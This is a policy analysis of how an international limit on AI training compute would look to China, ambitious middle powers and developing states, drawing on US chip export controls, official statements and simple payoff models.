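Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers the use of these chips to train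 models for Chinese companies, and data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because BIS thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on.

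At full speed, 750 H100s would take about 16 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, about five months to perform 10^25 and more than four years to perform 10^26. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips without a licence to break the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, but far too few to match the largest American runs. Splitting a run across several providers would not raise the licence-free limit, because the rule adds together data centres that share a workload.

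The controls may not last in this form. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for a law giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Congress had not passed that law when BIS issued the rule, so challengers could argue that BIS lacked the authority. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about it. Within about a year, Washington loosened the controls on one chip and tightened them on rented chips. A Chinese delegation deciding whether to sign a treaty meant to last for decades would have to guess what the controls would be for most of that time.

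### How far behind China is

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May by the American company that makes the Claude models, argues in detail for tighter controls. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study which estimated that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened the controls. That is close to the tenfold gap between states A and B in the invented three-state example.

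The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead, but calls such estimates uncertain. Chinese models are just as capable by some measures, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers are talented, exploit loopholes in the controls and distil American models on a large scale. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused them of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute, because it competes with Chinese developers and the agencies named Claude as one of the models those developers had distilled.

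Anthropic argues that chips matter even if China is only months behind with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Better algorithms don't replace compute, it says, because developers find them by running experiments, which use compute too. It also cites Chinese executives who say a chip shortage holds them back, one of whom described the effect of supplying American chips as "huge, really huge". It says the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who probably want to influence Washington. If so, Beijing's public statements don't reliably show what it would give up for more chips.

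### What the controls do to China's choice

In the three-state example, state B planned a run of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that tighter export controls would hold B to 10^25 and that failed controls would let it match A at 10^27. With r at 1.2 (how much each state values a smaller largest run) and k at 0.3 (how much it minds losing ground to its rival), a ban above 10^25 gives these payoffs:

| B's planned run (FLOP) | A's payoff | B's payoff |
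|---|---|---|
| 10^25, controls hold | −0.2 | 3.0 |
| 10^26, controls partly hold | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 10^27, controls fail | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B wants the limit most when the controls hold, because it gives up nothing while A gives up two orders of magnitude. But that is also the only row in which A refuses to sign, and a treaty needs both states. Effective controls therefore make the follower more interested in a limit and the leader more reluctant to accept one.

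How much this matters depends on how worried the leader is. A signs in all three cases if r is above 1.3 and refuses in all three if r is below 1, so the controls determine whether there is a treaty only when r is between 1 and 1.3.

The example also measures each state's position by its compute alone, which probably makes B look weaker than China is. A follower that can learn from the leader's models has a better outside option than its compute alone would give it. In Gan's main example, the follower catches up within a year if the leader halts.

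### Leverage or containment

Anthropic thinks tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation might "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that a close race would make safety agreements harder to reach, since companies would rush out models without enough testing and governments would avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. It also argues that talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States is far ahead, and that democracies need a lead to get good terms from authoritarian states.

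Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, which would require neither country to give up much. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a September 2026 essay, calling for a global slowdown that he said would need China's cooperation. In the same essay he asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic does not propose that the United States give up its lead in exchange for a limit.

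Restricting China's access to chips is hard to combine with asking it to accept a shared limit on AI. Export controls give the United States leverage over a treaty only if it would relax them in return for a Chinese signature, because otherwise Beijing gains no chips by signing. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the problem as Beijing might see it: if Washington restricts China's access to frontier compute while asking for its help on frontier safety, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Some proposals would trade chip access for a limit, though Washington may not agree to that.

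China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry. Chinese officials would say much the same whether they believed these claims or were using them to bargain. But they can easily find evidence for them. Bessent said in November that the United States "must stay ahead", and the rule on rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen.

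Chip export controls have not stopped Beijing from talking about AI. It agreed to a dialogue in May 2026 and continued it in September and November, while complaining about chips throughout. But talks commit China to very little, so its willingness to hold them doesn't show that it would accept a limit while the controls remain.

The two governments may also put off a deal because each thinks it gains from waiting, though they can't both be right. According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen thinks Xi's goal at the 2026 summits was to keep talking and drag things out. That would make sense if Beijing expects its own chips to improve. Bessent, who thinks Chinese chips are years behind, also has little reason to hurry.

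### Does China want a limit because it is behind?

Some American sceptics think that China already wants arms control for AI, and that this is a reason to refuse it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, give two reasons for China's supposed preference. First, they argue that Beijing intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Communist Party prevented its enforcement in China. They compare this to Germany's behaviour under the Versailles treaty and the Soviet Union's during the Cold War. Second, they argue that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

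The argument that China is behind is the stronger one, and it doesn't depend on cheating. A ban set at the American level would leave only Chinese developers room to grow. But American companies could still use their extra compute for experiments, and if Anthropic is right that these lead to better algorithms, the United States would keep part of its lead.

The evidence that China wants such a limit is thin. Dodge and Hochberg rely mainly on the Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization, both of which Beijing proposed in July 2025, but they describe these proposals as being about cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks. China could want a larger part in writing AI rules without wanting a ceiling on training runs.

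Dodge and Hochberg also say that verification is impossible, because nobody can inspect or cap computing time, model weights or engineering talent. That may be true of weights and talent. But Washington now caps the computing power that foreign data centres may rent to Chinese companies without a licence, and expects suppliers to check who their customers are. This is a limit on compute, though nobody knows yet how well it will work. Dodge and Hochberg say that Claude largely wrote the section containing their claim and that they edited it.

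Scher and Thiergart describe a different scenario, in which China mainly seeks checks on American development. This would fit a treaty signed while the export controls were working. If no Chinese developer could reach the limit, China would have little to hide and would mostly want to know whether American developers had stopped. Washington would need to learn less about China at first, and would already know from its licensing system where many of the chips were, though not the smuggled or Chinese-made ones.

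The United States would probably dislike this arrangement because its companies would face most of the inspections and have more secrets to lose. As Chinese developers approached the limit, Washington would want equally thorough inspections in China, which Beijing might then refuse. American negotiators would therefore want China to agree to those inspections at the start, when it would have little to lose by accepting them.

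### What Beijing has said

China's government does not appear to have proposed or rejected a limit on training compute, but its official statements cover slowing AI down, loss of control, chip controls and equal rights to develop.

On 14 September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about calls from Amodei, Elon Musk and others to slow down. He said AI concerned the well-being of all humanity, asked all parties to promote its open and inclusive development, and said that threat narratives and "malicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. In the reported remarks, Guo did not say whether China would slow down if others did. He may have been replying mainly to Amodei's description of China as a threat, which appeared in the same essay as his call to slow down.

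Xi has spoken more directly about the danger. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that governments must keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control", and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These are tools for supervising AI as it develops, so they would fit a licensing threshold much better than a ban. He also called for a "just and equitable" system of AI governance in the speech's title, which appears in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026).

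The ministry has consistently objected to American pressure. In April 2026, after the United States accused China of taking AI laboratories' intellectual property, Guo urged it to stop "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule on rented chips.

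The Foreign Ministry's fullest statement on equality is its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain, plainly a reference to American chip controls.

A uniform prohibition threshold would satisfy the principle of equal rights on paper, unlike a treaty that froze each country at its current level. But if the chip controls stayed in place, China could argue that its right to train models up to the threshold was only formal, because it lacked the chips to do so.

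### Chinese scholars and the people who quote them

Several prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and has told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, has warned of existential risks from models intelligent enough to deceive people. Both help lead China's AI safety institute, as does Xue Lan, a scientist who has said that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be.

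These statements come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo arguing that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. MIRI, whose researchers wrote the treaty draft with a ban at 10^24 FLOP, chose quotations that support its case. The memo quotes the 2023 initiative's support for an international institution but leaves out its passages on equal rights and supply chains. None of the quotations mentions a compute limit or an offer to stop training. They show that senior officials and scientists in China talk openly about losing control of AI, which weakens the claim that Beijing would treat the subject as an American invention but doesn't show what Beijing would give up.

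Scholars who study relations with the United States tend to talk about trade. He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization think tank, told Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to deal with the friction its chip rule had caused. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai expected the AI dialogue to lean towards trade issues after the May summit and to make practical progress on export controls and model governance. US officials, by contrast, have presented the dialogue as a way to manage risk. If Chinese negotiators shared the Fudan centre's expectation, they would probably raise chips in any discussion of a training limit.

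### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After they met again at the White House in September, the American side announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

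On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of them. The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent did not mention limits on training.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and China's published account of the meeting did not mention chip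 controls. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more military decisions, but its exact terms are unclear.

The leaders' next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Analysts expected the summit to focus on stability and extending the trade truce, which expires on 10 January.

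Agreements on testing and alerts could still make a limit easier to negotiate later. Governments that compare tests might come to agree on which capabilities are dangerous, and they could use an incident channel to ask about a suspicious data centre. But neither kind of agreement requires a state to reveal how much compute its developers use.

### American reluctance

Trump's position has varied. After the Shenzhen meeting, he announced joint guardrails and told reporters that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and he repeated that whoever wins the AI race wins, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. At the summit, he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, as VOA reported.

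Taken literally, the test about trillions of dollars would rule out a ban at 10^24 FLOP, because American companies would have to stop developing their main products. It might allow a limit just above their plans, which would destroy little value while their plans stayed the same. That is roughly where SALT I and Vladivostok set their ceilings. No one has publicly asked Trump about a specific number, and a limit that restrained nobody today could still look to him like regulation by foreigners.

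Bessent's objection would be harder to answer. He blames Chinese models for AI-based cyberattacks and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A treaty that stopped new training in both countries would leave existing Chinese models in use, including published ones that nobody can withdraw. By his argument, the United States would still need better models than China's to defend itself, even if China complied.

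U.S. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. She did not make this conditional on China doing the same.

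## Fast followers that want their own frontier models

China is the fast follower closest to the frontier, but several other governments are also paying for powerful models of their own. They call the aim sovereign AI, the ability to train and run capable models without depending on foreign suppliers. In mid-2026, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank CNAS, listed 185 projects that governments tie to national strategy and back with substantial public money. Governments want to keep sensitive data at home, build up local industry and serve their own languages. They also dislike relying on the United States and China, which have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI.

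Most of these projects are far from the frontier. Many adapt a published model, most often Meta's Llama, and only 21 train smaller models from scratch. Ten countries account for roughly 90% of the disclosed funding. France, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and India have produced their own large models, though France and South Korea have the strongest claim to be fast followers.

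### What they have trained and what they could train next

South Korea has published the most detail. In June 2025 its government launched a competition to build models about 95% as good as the world's best, and it gives the surviving teams chips and other support. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the resulting models, which uses 33 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). By a common rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token, its training would have taken about 1.6×10^24 FLOP. Its predecessor, described in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), had as many active parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or about 2×10^24 FLOP.

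These estimates leave out experiments and failed runs. CNAS lists 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips running for about 73 days for the older model. At full speed they would have done between 6×10^24 and 10×10^24 FLOP, which is an upper bound. By either method, the model used between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

The next Korean programme is much larger. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips. Companies would have to add private money, and the aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Parliament votes on the budget in December, and development would start in March 2027, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model starting next*. Assuming each Vera Rubin chip does the work of five H100s,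 the cluster running at full speed could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks and 10^27 in about eight months.

France's main developer is Mistral, a private company that the government has championed. Epoch AI puts its 2024 models Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2 at 1.1×10^25 and 2.1×10^25 FLOP, but labels both estimates low-precision. Mistral AI says it trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s, which would need about eleven weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP at half their peak speed. In March 2026 the company borrowed $830 million to install 13,800 newer Nvidia chips near Paris, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three months. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in four months.

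The Gulf states have spent heavily on data centres, but their known models are smaller than one would expect from that spending. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion, according to CNAS. Falcon 3, an Emirati model from December 2024, was trained with only about 7×10^23 FLOP, judging by the training data Tramel lists. The same arithmetic gives 3.8×10^24 for the Emirates' Falcon 180B of 2023. Saudi Arabia's largest known model belongs to the state oil company, Aramco.

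India's AI programme has a budget of $1.1 billion and supports a 105-billion-parameter model by the start-up Sarvam, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. If Sarvam trained the model on ten trillion tokens, the training used between 6×10^23 and 6×10^24 FLOP, depending on whether a tenth or all of the parameters were active at once.

| State | Training run or cluster | FLOP (all estimates) | Highest line passed |
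|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A.X K1 and A.X K2, 2026 | 2×10^24 and 1.6×10^24 | 10^24 |
| South Korea | 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, from 2027 | 10^26 in weeks, 10^27 in most of a year | 10^26, perhaps 10^27 |
| France | Mistral Large 2, 2024 | 2.1×10^25 | 10^25 |
| France | 13,800 chips near Paris | 10^26 in about three months | 10^26 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco Metabrain | 1.1×10^25 | 10^25 |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B, 2023 | 3.8×10^24 | 10^24 |
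| India | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model | 6×10^23 to 6×10^24 | 10^24 at most |

The rows for future clusters show what the hardware could do. None of these governments appears to have published a compute figure for its next run, and Mistral will probably use many of its chips to serve customers.

### A ban above their plans and below the leaders'

In the invented three-state example, each state did best when the ban was set exactly at the size of its own planned run. For South Korea and France that would be around 10^26, while the leaders' next runs would probably be at 10^27 or more. A ban between those levels would not constrain the followers at first and would stop the leaders from pulling further away. It would also help South Korea meet a target it defined relative to the frontier, because a Korean model at the limit would be as large as any new American one. Korea JoongAng Daily's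 *Korea splits AI push into two tracks amid confusion over sovereign model* quotes the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, as saying that the gap has widened since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026.

South Korea's AI law fits this preference. Its threshold, apparently 10^26, is about fifty times the compute of A.X K1, so the rule covers no known Korean model. But the new programme could exceed that threshold in 2027, and a delegation that had been comfortable with a ban at 10^26 might then ask for a higher limit.

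Followers may well not want to restrain the leaders at all, because their companies use American and Chinese models every day and many sovereign projects start from them. Of the 25 model projects in the CNAS index that name a base model, 14 use Llama. A ban that stopped Meta's next model would also stop the next improvement to those projects. States that mainly adapt models have more to lose this way than South Korea, which trains its own.

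### Why a licence may be worse than a high ban

A ban at 10^27 FLOP would require nothing of these states for now, but the draft by Scher and colleagues would require them to get American and Chinese approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP. SK Telecom's plan for A.X K2 assumed 512 Nvidia B200 chips, and even 512 of the slower H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in under six hours. Much of the team's ordinary experimental work would therefore need approval.

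Approval delays would hurt small programmes most. SK Telecom built A.X K1 in about four months, so waiting a month for approval would have made the project about a quarter longer.

Fast followers would find a licence from a national regulator, as in Aguirre's plan, much easier to accept. South Korea's government, for example, already decides which Korean teams receive state chips. Who issues the licence could matter more to these governments than whether the threshold is 10^24 or 10^25.

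### France, Germany and Italy in 2023

The best evidence of how ambitious followers treat such rules comes from the last weeks of the EU AI Act talks. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules on foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI because the danger lies in how people apply it, not in the underlying technology. They also thought untested rules on the models would hold back European companies trying to enter a global race.

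They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first, but governments could add them later if developers broke the codes.

France and Germany each had a company to protect. France had Mistral, which was seven months old and had a former French digital minister, Cédric O, as an adviser. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced a funding round of about $500 million. Days after negotiators reached a deal, President Macron complained that Europe was going to regulate things it would no longer produce, and pointed out that Britain would have no such rules.

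The final Act kept binding rules, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but the three governments got some of what they wanted. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice until formal standards exist. Models with openly published weights are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, an exemption that helped Mistral.

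In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Mistral released Mistral Large, which Epoch AI's rough estimate puts just over the 10^25 line. So France was resisting a rule that would soon apply to its leading developer, as the three-state example would predict. Such plans are uncertain, though. Germany's main developer, Aleph Alpha, turned away from competing on large general models in 2024, so it soon stopped needing the room Berlin had fought for.

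Italy fits less well because it had no comparable company, and its government may simply have disliked regulation. The dispute was also about rules that only the EU was adopting. A treaty would bind American and Chinese developers at home too, which would address part of Macron's complaint.

Mistral's later behaviour suggests the burden was tolerable. In July 2025 its chief executive joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act, but the company then agreed to sign the code of practice. But supervision from Brussels is easier to accept than supervision from Washington and Beijing.

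### What American supply decisions have taught them

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule on AI chip exports that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including France, Germany, Italy and South Korea, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy practically none. Every other country, including India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and approved companies and governments that signed agreements with Washington could get more.

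Those caps indirectly limited training. A country that put all 50,000 chips into one run could reach 10^26 FLOP in just over three weeks, but would need about eight months for 10^27 even at full speed. The rule also split the EU, because only ten of its 27 members were in the favoured group.

The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to most destinations, although companies from the favoured countries were exempt. It did not cover published weights. India or Saudi Arabia could therefore have faced American controls on both the chips for a large model and the finished model.

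The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The next shock affected allies as well. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government ordered the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could do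 the same things.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this restriction the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department lifted it after less than three weeks. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access as Commerce Department Lifts Export* that the department had never explained the order.

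When South Korea announced the next stage of its competition in August, Ryu said that export controls centred on one country's own interests were becoming a reality, and that this made home-grown models more urgent for security and economic sovereignty (OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*). The order was probably not the main reason for the new programme, though. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the ministry was already consulting experts in May, and Ryu also stressed how quickly the models were improving.

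Training at home would not free South Korea from American decisions either, since more than four-fifths of the planned public money would go on Nvidia chips. CNAS observes that a national data centre only moves a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. But delivered chips are harder to take back than online access to a model. After June 2026, a follower would have reason to value room to train under a treaty more than a promise of access to American models.

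### The case for strict limits

Some advocates think these countries have misjudged their interests and, if they can't win a race, would gain most by stopping it. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence have proposed that middle powers (influential states without frontier developers) form a coalition without waiting for Washington or Beijing. The coalition would start once its members had a fifth of the world's economic output and population. It would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders and impose harsher sanctions on anyone who continued dangerous research.

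Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, takes a more moderate position. Hemmadi's *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone in the race to control* reports his view that Canada must join other democracies in both regulating and building AI, or the United States, China and their companies will dominate it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that middle powers cannot enforce a pause but can draft limits that rivals would not propose to each other.

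The three-state example shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose South Korea plans a run of 10^26, the leader plans one of 10^27, and Seoul has no rivalry with the leader. Keep r, the value of taking one order of magnitude off the world's largest run, at 0.8. South Korea's payoff then depends on how much it minds losing each order of magnitude of its own:

| Weight on its own lost compute | Ban at 10^26 | Ban at 10^25 | Ban at 10^24 |
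|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

The argument for strict limits applies to the top row, where a Korean model would never compete and Korea would lose little by giving it up. A government in the bottom row sees its own model as insurance against being cut off and would refuse any threshold below its plans. Washington's order in June 2026 gave governments a reason to move toward the bottom row.

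Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that middle powers could train frontier models together. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Partners in such a project would want a treaty threshold high enough for one large joint training run, and perhaps a rule that counted the run once rather than once for each partner.

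Forethought, a research group, expects American companies to build superintelligence and advises middle powers to help the United States beat China in return for guarantees. A state following that advice would have little reason to support a ban that restricted the United States. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation advises middle powers to compete at using AI instead of training it. A government that did so could sign a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP without giving up any runs of its own, but it would also give up the better foreign models it had planned to use.

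## States far from the frontier and the charge of lasting dependency

A state with no prospect of training a frontier model could complain that the treaty would leave it permanently dependent on foreign technology, even though it seems to have nothing to lose from a high limit. In the three-state example, state C planned a run of 10^24 FLOP, so it gave up nothing under a ban at 10^26. The ban gave it a payoff of 0.8 because the world's largest run shrank.

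One reason is that C would get most of the safety without signing. If the United States and China stopped their largest training runs, the danger would fall for everyone. C would be deciding only whether to accept the treaty's inspectors, approvals and chip rules, so it would judge the treaty mainly by those.

C might also want larger runs later, but in the example this alone would deter only states that care little about the danger. Suppose the ban is at 10^25 and C is certain that it will eventually want a run of 10^26. C would lose one order of magnitude while the world's largest run shrank by two, so it would still gain if r, the value it puts on reducing the danger, is above 0.5. If C sees only a one in five chance of wanting the larger run, r has to exceed only 0.1. But the example leaves out the drawbacks of relying on others for chips and models, which are the main complaint.

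### When a limit would start to bind

The price of a training run shows how far a state that has never trained a large model is from each limit. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and works at half its rated speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours and costs about $1.4 million. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek-V3's estimated 3×10^24 FLOP would cost $4.2 million, while DeepSeek put the cost of that run at about $5.6 million. If chips also do 30% more computing per dollar each year, roughly the long-run trend, a run of any given size will get cheaper each year.

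| Limit (FLOP) | Cost of reaching it now | In five years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | $0.4 million | $0.1 million |
| 10^25 | $14 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| 10^26 | $140 million | $38 million | $10 million |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | $380 million | $100 million |

These figures cover only the final training run. Salaries, data, experiments and failed attempts can cost several times as much, and a country also needs engineers who know how to train a large model.

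A ban at 10^24 would stop many states from doing something they could soon afford. Brazil plans to invest about $4 billion in AI over four years, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a Fudan University report. A 10^26 run would cost about 3.5% of that. A ban at 10^27 would not constrain most governments for a decade or more.

A licensing threshold of 10^22 would bind at once, since renting that much computing costs only about $14,000.

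### Who has the chips

Most countries could pay for a 10^24 training run but have no chips at home to do it on. Oxford University researchers mapped where the large cloud companies rent out AI chips and found them in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 24 had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had only chips suited to running finished models. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the total as 32 and reports that more than 150 nations have virtually no access to the computing power needed to train modern models.

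The divide also exists within the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. *The geography of AI compute*, a study the OECD published, found that only 13 members had chips for training AI models in their public clouds. Four more had chips for running models, and the other 21 had neither.

These counts cover only chips that the public can rent, so they miss machines belonging to governments, universities and private companies. They are also at least a year old, and some countries have built data centres since. They probably overstate the number of states with no chips, but they probably don't understate the number with many.

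The location of AI chips is also a poor guide to who owns them. ITPro reported 132 sites with AI chips, of which 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. American companies ran 87 sites worldwide, according to The Decoder, so many of the chips in other countries belong to American companies.

The location of chips matters for a treaty that works by controlling them. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that states with AI chips on their territory are likely to be better placed to impose rules on AI than states without them. Suppose a laboratory in Ghana rents chips in an American company's data centre in South Africa. The company, the South African authorities and the treaty's inspectors would all have more influence over the laboratory's training run than Ghana's government.

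Suppliers have already attached conditions to chips. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* cites a New York Times report that an Emirati firm agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia chips. The NZ Herald reports that some officials are alarmed at how much they depend on foreign companies and governments for computing power. The market for finished models is also concentrated. Third World Network, which campaigns on development issues, cites a RAND estimate that American models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%.

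A treaty could tighten these conditions. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country could obey a limit it never expected to reach and still need American and Chinese consent to build its own chip industry.

### What their governments have said

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the United Nations General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it.

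Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, came closest to discussing a limit. He told the Security Council that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He meant that a few countries or companies might use a slowdown to control access to the technology. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects his remarks and those of other governments.

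Some speakers seemed to put little weight on the danger. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said his country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI preemptively. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. A ban at 10^24 might already restrict that right, since the Indian company Sarvam may have passed that level.

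Others cared more about who writes the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every state should have the opportunity to shape them. South Africa's foreign minister asked for an African role and linked the issue to the continent's minerals, as did the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines much of the world's cobalt. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely use technology designed elsewhere or receive standards they had not helped write (The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026)).

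The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that issues joint statements with China, has set out the complaint most fully. In May 2026, Uruguay's delegation argued in the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) that developing countries must not remain "mere consumers" of AI. It warned that restricting the flow of technology could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and asked that rules leave each government room to set its own policy. It also called any approach that excludes most of the world's population unacceptable, and a compute treaty drafted by Washington and Beijing would be such an approach.

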